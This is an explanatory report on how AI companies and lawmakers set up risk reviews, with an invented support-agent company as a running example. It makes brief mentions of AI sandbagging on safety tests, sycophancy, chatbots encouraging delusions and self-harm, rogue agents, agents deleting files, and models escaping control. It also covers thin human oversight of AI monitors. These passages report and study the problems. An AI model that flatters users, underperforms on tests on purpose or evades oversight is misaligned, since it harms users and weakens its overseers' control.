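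Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had become the second leading AI developer to disclose that it had temporarily paused some advanced training over concerns about rogue agents (*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

### What a list of tracked risks leaves out

OpenAI tracks an ability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria. Job losses aren't on the company's list, and applying the criteria to them suggests why.

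| Criterion | Whether job losses would meet it |
|---|---|
| Plausible: there is a path from the ability to severe harm | Probably |
| Measurable: tests of the model can closely track the potential for harm | Doubtful, because much depends on what employers do |
| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Possibly, across a whole economy |
| Net new: the same outcome wasn't possible with earlier tools | Arguable, because older software also replaced workers |
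| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it | Probably not, because the harm builds over years and governments can respond |

This is one reading of the criteria, and an economist might disagree with several rows. But a risk has to meet all five criteria, so a gradual harm that people can repair doesn't qualify, however large it is.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its list on April 15, 2025, nine days before the sycophancy rollout began, because it didn't fit the criteria. The company argued that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It said it would continue to deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. There is no sign that the removal caused the sycophancy release, and a test of political persuasion might not have detected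 flattery.

A related risk later returned to one of OpenAI's lists. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, includes "harmful manipulation", such as interfering in elections. Unlike cyberattacks, manipulation has no defined levels of risk, so there is no threshold that would set off a review. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

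The same document counts a risk as severe if, for example, a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Job losses spread over thousands of employers and several years aren't a single incident, even if their total cost is far higher.

Some evidence suggests that the risks on the list are the ones that get worked on. In its second account of the sycophancy release, OpenAI admitted that its process for reviewing general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than the one for tracked safety risks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. They weren't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so the company didn't see how common disturbing conversations were.

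This doesn't prove that a list causes neglect, since a company may list the risks it would have worked on anyway. There is also a good case for keeping the list short. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. If a company tracked 50 risks with the same staff, it would probably test most of them badly.

A second list with lighter duties is a possible compromise. OpenAI has one for abilities, such as deliberately doing badly on safety tests, that don't meet its criteria but may contribute to severe harm. It commits to studying these abilities and developing ways to measure them. An agent company could put job effects on a similar list, with a named researcher and a yearly report, before it knows enough to set a threshold.

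### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review

Microsoft has run a review of sensitive uses since 2019. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), a product needs this review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- have a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities, as when a system decides who gets priority for health care
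- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine human rights, as cameras in public spaces might do to the right of assembly

Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to the OECD, says that teams must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI of such uses and take additional governance steps. The office then works with the team on the conditions for developing and releasing the product.

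Teams submitted more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly a quarter of the more than 1,900 submitted since the programme began. Over 30% of the year's cases involved agents or related kinds of automation, and nearly 30% were products built for particular customers. Microsoft also carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release. For these, employees answer a few factual questions, and software uses the answers to select the requirements that apply. Microsoft has added quality checks to this process.

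The case numbers show that the review is in regular use, but not how often it changes a product. In 2023 Microsoft said it had declined to build and deploy some AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. Refusals are easier to notice than quiet improvements to a product, so a useful report would count both.

The support agent might not need this review. It answers customers, whereas an agent that screened job applicants would clearly affect their life opportunities. A client later decides not to advertise a vacancy, and a strict reviewer could call that a consequential effect on somebody's opportunities. But the team fills in the form first, and it would probably think of the customers who use the agent rather than whoever might have been hired.

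### How many reviewers a company needs

Suppose a company launches 400 products and updates a year, and its teams declare 30% of them sensitive. That makes 120 reviews. If one person can do 50 a year, the company needs 2.4 reviewers. With only two, it would fall 20 reviews behind every year or have to spend less time on each.

Suppose also that 20 of the 400 launches carry a serious societal harm, and that teams declare 60% of those. The reviewers then see 12 of them and never see the other 8. Hiring a third reviewer would shorten the queue but wouldn't reveal any of the 8, because nobody has sent them for review.

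The picture changes if teams declare 80% of the harmful launches and everything else stays the same.

| | 60% declared | 80% declared |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful launches reviewed | 12 | 16 |
| Harmful launches missed | 8 | 4 |
| Total reviews | 120 | 124 |
| Reviewers needed | 2.4 | 2.48 |

Better declarations halve the number of misses and take less than a tenth of a reviewer's time. In practice they would take more, because questions broad enough to identify four more harmful launches would also bring in harmless ones, and every 50 of those would require another reviewer. Even in the original example, only one review in ten involves a serious harm, so reviewers may start to approve products by habit.

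A real company wouldn't know that it had missed eight launches, but it could estimate the number by reviewing a random sample of the 280 launches that teams didn't declare. A sample of 50 would take one reviewer a year and find about 1.4 of the eight on average (8 × 50 ÷ 280). This is a slow way to find harmful products, but it would show whether the company can trust the declarations and which questions teams misunderstand.

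### Whether forced reflection changes the work

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that a review is worth having. Two studies tested whether academic researchers change their work when required to consider its effects on society.

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review requires researchers to complete a risk review before they can receive certain grants. Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them, and a panel of academics from several disciplines discusses the statement with them. In *Ethics and society review* (2021), Bernstein, Levi and colleagues evaluated the review's first year with a large AI grant programme. Of the researchers they surveyed, 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

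These results are encouraging but uncertain. The survey was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 58% ran from 37% to 77%. Researchers were also judging their own work, and may have wanted to please the colleagues who set up the review. Nobody compared the projects with similar ones that hadn't been reviewed.

At some AI conferences, reviewers can flag a submitted paper for ethical concerns. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examined what researchers did after their papers were flagged. The study searched 47,893 submissions to one of these conferences, ICLR, and found 2,498 with flags. Of these, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. The researchers traced 446 of those that later appeared in a new public version, and compared the parts relevant to the concern in the old and new versions.

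No relevant change was found in 217 of the 446 cases, and in another 153 the authors had mainly changed how they described or discussed the problem. In total, 83% of cases had no change to the methods or procedures in question. In the other 76, authors had made changes such as removing personal identifiers, adding safety tests or obtaining consent.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them from the next version if the paper was rejected. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so a new set of reviewers might not raise it again or know that anyone had.

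The 83% may understate the effect of flags. The study leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and it doesn't follow the flagged papers that the conference accepted, whose authors had the strongest reason to keep their promises. But some of the 76 papers may have changed for reasons other than the flag. Only three of the 25 invited authors agreed to an interview, so the authors' motives are less certain than the counts.

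The 58% and the 17% measure different things, so they don't show that one review works three times as well as the other. Still, the timing of each review and the reviewers' leverage probably matter. Stanford's panel sees a project before the work starts and can delay its funding. Conference reviewers usually see a project after the authors have collected their data and finished most of their experiments, and they lose their influence once they reject the paper. Nishi and colleagues recommend earlier reviews and want authors to disclose previous flags when they resubmit a paper.

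An agent team can use both ideas. The central group's early assessment already covers the first. For the second, the team can keep any unresolved concern on record for the next release. Without that record, a product manager could promise to call more clients, postpone the launch by a month, and then present the product to a different reviewer who doesn't know about the promise.

### A trigger for the support agent

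The company in the example could use two triggers for job effects. One is a factual question on the form that starts every project: "Will the agent, by default, complete work that clients' staff do now?" A developer can answer this from the design without judging whether the effect is harmful. If the answer is yes, the plan would go to the central group for assessment.

The other trigger is a measurement. The 20 largest clients originally hired 160 entry-level support staff a year, and two such yearly totals would typically differ by √(160 + 160), or about 18, even if nothing had changed. The company could require a review when hiring falls by twice that amount, 36. Chance alone would cause this about one year in 40, and the fall of 40 that the engineer found would have triggered a review. The reviewers would still need the comparison with companies that don't use the agent.

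The choice of baseline matters even more for a slow harm. Suppose hiring starts at 160 people a year and falls by 5% every year. The yearly drop is never more than eight, so a trigger that compares each year with the last would never go off. But by the fifth year, hiring would be down by 36 from the original 160.

Five years is a long time to wait. If the company set the trigger at a fall of 18 from the original level, it would go off in the third year, but chance alone would also set it off about one year in six. Those false alarms are probably acceptable if the review takes a few days, but not if every alarm holds up a release.

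## Checking whether the change in attention lasts

Suppose the company in the running example makes all these changes. Every project form asks whether the agent will do work that clients' staff do now, a fall in hiring triggers a review, and the executive answers warnings in writing. A year later, all three rules could still be in place while the team spends its time much as it did before the first audit.

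### Three ways a reform fades

One way the change can fail to last is decoupling, where the team fills in the form and the central group reads it, but the release goes ahead as planned whatever the group finds. A long run of reviews that never change a product suggests decoupling. One unchanged release means little, because the plan may have been good. After 50 in a row, either the reviewers have no influence or teams are sending them only harmless products.

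A reform can also lose the people who kept it going, as when the engineer takes another job or the executive who supported her moves to a different division. If the engineer leaves, the records may still name her as the risk owner even though nobody has called a client since the month she left.

Third, the team may return to its old priorities once a crisis passes. After a damaging news story, job effects might come first on the agenda, then move to the end when a competitor releases a cheaper agent. If an auditor finds the item marked "postponed" three times in a row, that is probably when the team's attention shifted.

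In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply lessons from industrial and transport disasters to AI. They warn of people carrying out risk management for its own sake, without checking whether it reduces risk. They also describe a "drift towards failure", in which an organization gradually stops following procedures that seem unnecessary, so a reform can lapse without anyone deciding to abandon it.

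### Drug companies after a serious error

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, studied how companies return to their old priorities. They developed a theory from the accidents that destroyed the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, then tested it on all the pharmaceutical firms that introduced drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration between 1997 and 2004.

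Of the 146 companies, 48 had a serious drug error in that period, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). Such an error can lead the company to withdraw the drug for safety reasons, or the regulator to refuse it or require a new boxed warning on its label. The researchers treated drug testing and scientific articles connected to new clinical trials as signs that a company was focused on safety, and patent applications as a sign that it was focused on innovation.

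After a serious error, companies did more testing, published more about trials and applied for significantly fewer patents. These effects then diminished, and the activities that displaced safety work led to further errors. Polidoro told UT Austin News that no data point in the sample supported the idea that a company could be equally good at two competing goals. Instead, companies moved back and forth between them.

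The researchers attribute the forgetting to staff turnover, reorganizations, new leaders, tension with investors and complacency after a long period without errors. *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* in Becker's Hospital Review adds that outside pressure eases when the media and the public turn to something else.

These measures are only indirect evidence of attention. A company may run more trials because a regulator demands them, and paying for them may leave less money for the research that produces patents. Some of the later decline may also be appropriate, since a company that has fixed a fault no longer needs to investigate it.

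Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, combine the drug study with Ocasio's theory in a simulation. In their model, a serious error raises attention towards a target level. Between errors, attention falls in proportion to its current level, which gives this formula:

attention after t months = starting attention × e^(−t/T)

T sets how slowly attention erodes. If T were 12 months, a team that spent eight person-days a month on safety just after an incident would spend about three a month after one year and one a month after 25 months. The 12 months is invented, and Liu and Triantis added no new data, so the model illustrates the pattern but doesn't establish how fast attention erodes.

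In the simulation, firms that put more emphasis on safety had fewer errors and so learned less from failure. A team can partly avoid this by studying near misses, as Kroll and colleagues recommend. For the support agent, that means discussing deletions the confirmation step blocked as well as those that destroyed a customer's files.

Job losses may never start this cycle. Attention that began with a newspaper article can fade in the same way, and there may be no accident to revive it.

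### What changes after a crisis

Kudesia and Lang's *Toward an attention-based view of crises* synthesizes 80 qualitative case studies of crises. In their account, a crisis involves a failure of the structures that shape attention, and people respond by trying to transform those structures. These structures exist largely in everyday practices, which can both cause a crisis and help resolve it. Kudesia and Lang also argue that organization charts now reveal less about structure, and that the quality of attention matters more than the quantity.

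Suppose an AI agent deletes thousands of files and the company appoints a head of agent safety. If staff at incident meetings still close every case as a permissions bug, the practice that let earlier warnings go unheeded has not changed. An auditor should therefore sit in on some ordinary meetings as well as reading about the new role.

The synthesis builds theory from existing case studies, all of them about crises, so it can't show how often a reform lasts or whether organizations change their attention as deeply without a crisis. In *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context*, Broekema (2025) is still trying to encourage research on how organizations lose what they have learned.

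### Ethics work that lasts without changing products

Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. In the resulting paper, *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), they asked whether ethics practices had become permanent and, separately, whether those practices had changed any products.

The ethics staff often made their practices permanent. They introduced release procedures, documentation and software tools that many teams could reuse. But Ahlawat and colleagues found "significant decoupling" between these practices and the direction of products. The staff had no authority over products, depended on support from leaders and found it hard to convey harms that hadn't happened yet. Their aims also conflicted with product teams' deadlines and plans for new features.

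They made more progress when they presented their work as legal compliance or product quality. The researchers call the result "minimum viable ethics" because it leaves little room for problems that involve neither. An agent that works reliably and breaks no law but reduces hiring at client companies would be one such problem.

Access to products could also depend on individuals. One interviewee's ethics team had managers, engineers and designers but no product of its own, so it had to find products to work on. The product teams that agreed were often those where somebody had a personal interest in ethics and the time to help. If that person leaves, the ethics team may lose its access even if nobody cancels the programme.

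The interviews record what ethics workers thought before AI agents were widely sold, so the study is now mainly history. Newer work gives little sign that the problem has gone away. In 2026 Kroll and colleagues still listed symbolic compliance among the hazards of AI development.

### Meta's product risk reviews

A compulsory review can continue while the people doing it change, as has happened at Meta. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has supervised how Meta handles personal data since 2012. A $5 billion settlement that took effect in 2020 requires the company to review the privacy risks of new and modified products before release. Meta's reviewers also came to ask whether a change could harm minors or spread misleading content.

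People did almost all of this work until 2025. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) cites internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments.

1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases, an AI system gives an instant decision, which identifies risks and sets requirements.
3. The team confirms that it has met the requirements, then launches.
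4. People review the project only in some cases, for instance if it involves new risks or the team asks for their opinion.

Previously, an update couldn't reach billions of users until risk assessors had approved it.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, keeping human experts for "novel and complex issues" and auditing the system's decisions. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, because people can only do so much. She added that people still have to check the system.

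The documents suggested a wider plan than Meta's reply did. The company was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent or false content. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't evaluate them mainly on privacy. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive thought Meta would become less likely to prevent harm to outsiders.

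Meta disputes part of this in its *Privacy progress update*, which describes privacy as a core component of how the company evaluates its engineering teams. Krieger had left three years before the plan became public, so the incentives may have improved since. But Allyn and Bond report that Meta also evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch, and the update doesn't explain whether privacy or speed counts for more when they conflict.

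In October 2025 Meta reportedly cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reported the company's reason, which was that technology could now handle routine processes. The new system was in use by March 2026. Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that AI did a first pass in most cases while experts checked its accuracy and concentrated on new and serious problems, and that manual work was to be "the fallback".

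One clear advantage of the system is that it can examine proposals and code while a team is still writing them, when they are easy to change. Meta also asks senior experts to decide on products that its internal requirements don't cover, then turns their decisions into new requirements, so some of the experts' knowledge remains after they leave. But somebody first has to notice that a requirement is missing, which is unlikely for a harm such as job loss.

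Meta reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, or 21,600 a year. If AI decided 90% of them, people would still decide 2,160 a year. Protti writes that "the results are clear" but gives no count of products that reviewers changed, delayed or stopped. Without that count, outsiders can't tell whether the automated system is finding more problems or letting more of them through.

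Two court cases in 2026 concerned related failures. In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and change how young people use its apps (Smalley, 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections*). The settlement resolved accusations that Meta had known its apps were addictive and hidden the findings. If the accusations were true, people inside the company had noticed the harm and the products hadn't changed enough. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for lying to the public about data privacy (Law360, *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). Neither case tested the automated reviews, so neither shows that they work worse than the old ones.

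The authority behind the privacy review is also in dispute. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that in November a lawyer for Meta argued that only a federal court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the 2020 settlement. As of late 2026, Meta still conducts many privacy reviews, but the public has no good measure of their effect.

AI companies are handing over review work too. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity a week and people read about 50 of them, so people mostly look where another system directs them.

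### When a company rewrites its own commitment

A company can also weaken a commitment openly. In 2023 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks from its models, included a promise to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, no longer includes a promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the industry should do. It also adds a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances.

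When Anthropic announced the change, it said that tests often hadn't shown clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

TIME reported the revision as Anthropic dropping its flagship safety pledge. Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, told the magazine he welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but worried that without firm thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm.

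Anthropic discovered the problem with the tests by using its policy. A company that can't measure a threshold should admit it and try something else. Competition is a weaker reason, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause matters mainly when pausing is expensive. Anthropic could answer that it had hoped other developers and governments would adopt similar rules, and has since learned how few did.

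The new reports have been of some use because they gave METR public statements to check, as it did with the August report. Anthropic also paused training later in the year, so dropping the promise didn't mean it would never stop. But that pause was voluntary, and it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if pausing might mean losing the lead. The changes to measurement and reporting therefore look like learning, while the removal of an obligation to stop looks like erosion.

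An agent team can check changes to its own rules by asking what the old rule would have required this year. Suppose the company raises its hiring trigger from a fall of 36 to a fall of 50, saying it wants fewer false alarms. The old trigger would have gone off by chance only about one year in 40, so false alarms can't have been much of a problem. It would also have caught the fall of 40 that the engineer found, which the new trigger would miss. The company may have another good reason for the change, but it should have to write it down before the new trigger takes effect.

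### Four figures to check every year

A yearly check can reveal all three kinds of fading if it counts results as well as activity. The figures below are invented and cover the whole company. The last row counts work on harms that don't affect a product's targets, such as job losses at client companies.

| Figure | First year | Second year | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews held | 120 | 150 | Split one review into several, or count forms that nobody discussed |
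| Products changed because of a review | 30 | 12 | Count new wording in a document, or plant an easy fault for reviewers to find |
| Releases delayed by a review | 6 | 1 | Announce an early date and then "delay" a release that was never going to be ready |
| Person-days on harms with no product metric | 60 | 20 | Relabel security work, or book time to meetings that lead to nothing |

The number of reviews rose by 25%, but the share that changed a product fell from 25% to 8%. A company that published only the first row could announce the increase without disclosing the decline.

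This fall could mean that the reviews have become a formality, or that teams have learned what reviewers want and now include it in their plans from the start. To find out, an auditor can compare the plans that teams submitted each year. If the second year's plans already contain the safeguards that reviewers used to ask for, the reform is probably working. If they contain the same faults and reviewers have stopped objecting, the reform probably isn't working.

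With so few delays, the fall from six to one is suggestive at most, since chance alone would typically shift the difference between two such years by about √(6 + 1), or 2.6. The drop from 60 person-days to 20 is more worrying. Better designs might reduce the need for changes, but they don't explain why the company is spending less time finding out what happened to entry-level hiring. The auditor should check whether one person's departure accounts for most of the drop.

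Someone outside the product teams should collect the figures, using the same definitions each year. That person can ask to see the designs from before and after the review for a sample of the products that teams list as changed. A delay should count only if the team had recorded the original release date before the review and the product was otherwise ready. The auditor can repeat the baseline audit to measure person-days. Covering the same weeks each year helps to keep a big launch from distorting the comparison.

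Managers shouldn't receive targets for any of the four figures. A product manager who has to show ten changes a year will find ten, whether or not they are needed, and a reviewer who has to delay three releases may pick the three that matter least. The auditor should also read the full record of a few reviews, because one well-informed argument about whether the agent should answer customers on its own can matter more than 20 completed forms.

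A low number in the last row isn't always a failure. If the team has decided in writing to leave job losses to the policy department, the auditor should check whether that department received the figures it was promised and whether anyone there read them.

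## Writing laws that change what developers attend to

All the rules in the running example belong to the company, which can drop them when the market changes. A law is harder to drop, and it can change the same parts of a firm that Ocasio described. It can put a risk on a form, create a position that somebody has to fill, or open a channel. It can also make an outsider, such as a state attorney general, a player whose reaction managers have to consider.

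Lawmakers have five main tools for changing what developers attend to: a duty to assess named risks, a duty to assign responsibility, a protected reporting channel, a deadline for incident reports, and liability for harm. Recent rules on advanced AI in California, New York and the European Union use several of the first four, while liability comes mostly from older law.

### Which companies the new rules cover

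The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

Developers have no duties under New York's RAISE Act until it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that New York now also uses revenue to decide which developers count as large.

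In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, was due to take on its full enforcement role on August 2, 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery.

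A company that builds a support agent on another developer's model would normally fall outside all three. The model's developer may be covered, and the code requires that developer to consider what software customers may build the model into. But the code applies to models rather than finished AI systems, so the people who choose the agent's default settings have no duties under it.

### A duty to assess named risks

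Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them, uses outside assessors and makes sure its staff follow the process. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the company's own framework. This lets the state enforce what would otherwise be a voluntary promise. But even the smallest company that counts as "large" takes in more than $1 million a day in revenue, so the publicity of a lawsuit probably matters more than the penalty.

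A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of making a material change. The rule suggested earlier for the hiring trigger is a little stricter, because the company would have to write down its reasons before the change took effect.

The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk narrowly, requiring a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The loss of support jobs over several years doesn't fit any part of this definition, since the agent is doing what its buyers want.

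The EU code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It also requires that evaluation teams have enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, and the European Commission's text gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. If attention includes time and effort, this requirement regulates it directly.

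Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, using a list of examples that includes economic security, public mental health, privacy and concentration of power. Job loss isn't on that list by name, but "economic security" could cover it. To count as systemic, a risk must have three essential characteristics.

The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, which widespread job loss could have. It must be able to spread from model provider to agent company to client, which the risk of job loss clearly can. It must also be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, but a provider could object that cheaper models answer support queries too. How quickly the harm happens and how hard it is to reverse count towards the assessment but aren't essential, whereas OpenAI's own criteria exclude a harm that builds slowly and that people can repair. A model provider could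 therefore reasonably include job loss or leave it out.

### A duty to make someone responsible

The code is more specific about responsibility than either state law appears to be. A signatory assigns it at four levels:

- A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or product, own it and pass parts of it to managers below them.
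- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work, and can't also run research or product development.
- An audit function checks whether the arrangements are adequate.

Eight of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 had no dedicated risk officer in their frameworks, so the third level may require some developers to create that role. SB 53 requires only that the framework describe "internal governance practices".

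The code addresses the conflict between expertise and independence by dividing the work between two people. The head of product knows which settings the company can change, and the monitoring executive has no stake in a launch. But the measure on responsibilities doesn't give the monitoring executive the power to delay a release, so a company could comply by appointing someone independent and then ignoring them.

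Signatories must also give people the staff, money, information and computing power that their responsibilities require. A company that named a risk owner but gave them no time to do the work wouldn't meet this standard. Under the same rule, an agent company would have to give the engineer time to call clients even when a deadline was close.

### A protected channel

California's SB 53 has unusually concrete rules on internal warnings. A large developer must let certain employees anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Every month, it must update the person who made the report on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

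These rules cover two of the points where a warning can stop. A manager can't keep every report from the directors, and an employee who hears nothing for two months knows the company has broken its duty. But a status update doesn't have to include a decision or the reasons for it. If the engineer used such a channel three weeks before a launch, the agent could be on sale before she received her first update or any director saw her figures.

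SB 53 also protects these employees from retaliation. If a dismissed employee shows that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

However, the California Legislature limited the protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a support product wouldn't qualify, even at a large developer. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report legal violations, but it wouldn't cover a report that a client is hiring fewer people, because that isn't illegal.

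New York legislators dropped whistleblower protections and independent audits from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU code asks signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and lists possible signs of one, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns. Such surveys could reveal that staff are afraid to speak up, which a count of reports would miss. The signs are only examples, so a company can choose others.

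### A deadline for incident reports

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York will allow 72 hours for ordinary reports, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine describes a 24-hour rule for imminent danger there too.

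The EU code sets the deadline for reporting an incident by the type of harm. Signatories have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They then update the report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If a support agent deleted a hospital's records and a patient died, the model's provider would have ten days to report the death after learning that its model was involved.

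A deadline moves an incident ahead of work that has no date, but the time allowed starts only when the company knows about the problem. This means a developer can avoid missing deadlines by not looking for incidents. The European Commission's code reduces this problem by requiring signatories to check media and police reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and other companies to report incidents. California requires a way for the public to report incidents directly to the state.

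Neither kind of deadline works when nobody can name the day a harm became an incident, as with the 20 clients' hiring. A regular report would work better. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, normally every three months. A similar report on automated work could be due every year, whether or not anyone had noticed a problem.

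### Liability and the suits against OpenAI

The new state laws add little to the rights of people harmed by AI. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 doesn't make developers liable for downstream harm. Its predecessor, SB 1047, would have required them to take steps against misuse of their models, but the governor vetoed it. In New York, the attorney general enforces the RAISE Act and private individuals can't sue under it, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

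Lawsuits therefore have to rely mainly on other law. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, which are still unproven, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

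Before a suit like this, the harm is scattered among households that don't know about one another. An attorney general can collect the cases, identify what they have in common and put them into one complaint against the company. The company's lawyers then have to answer by a certain date, and they need product teams to explain what they knew and why they released the product. Directors will ask how much the case could cost. Even if the company wins, the suit puts the harm on their agenda and makes someone responsible for dealing with it.

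The effect would also show in the invented priority score. The societal harm scored 500 because only 1% of its $1 million loss reached the company. If the company's lawyers see a one-in-five chance that it will have to pay half the loss, the expected payment adds ten percentage points to its share. The score then rises to 5,500, slightly above the 5,000 for deleted files.

This is much harder to do for job loss. Someone who took dangerous medical advice from a chatbot may have a record of the conversation and a hospital bill. But a person whom the agent maker's client never hired has no transcript, and may not know that the job would otherwise have existed. Even if 40 such people came forward, the agent's maker could blame the client's own decision, a weak economy or a competing product.

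The agent's maker may also have done nothing unlawful. Companies are generally free to sell tools that save labour, and employers are generally free not to replace someone who leaves. Laws on mass layoffs don't help much, because they place duties on the employer, and a client that simply recruits fewer people lays nobody off.

The attorneys general can also argue that the company misled people about its product, an argument that would rarely be available for job loss. Suppose the support agent's maker advertised that its product "never costs anyone a job" while it had the engineer's figures. An attorney general might call that deceptive. But the company could respond by deleting the claim from its website, and its clients would hire no more people than before.

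Fear of a lawsuit can also discourage a company from collecting figures. Liability therefore works better alongside a duty to investigate, which makes it risky not to investigate too.

Legislators could instead charge companies a levy on automated work, which wouldn't require identifying the people who lost out. The levy would also apply to uses of AI that increase employment, and researchers can't yet tell how large each effect is.

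### What reaches an agent product

Rules for particular uses of AI can cover an agent built on someone else's model. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are the main example, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include screening job applicants, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The European Union said it postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for checking products were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

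Most systems already on the market by those dates will have to meet the requirements only if their design later changes significantly. This gives companies some reason to launch before the deadline, and perhaps to avoid redesigns afterwards.

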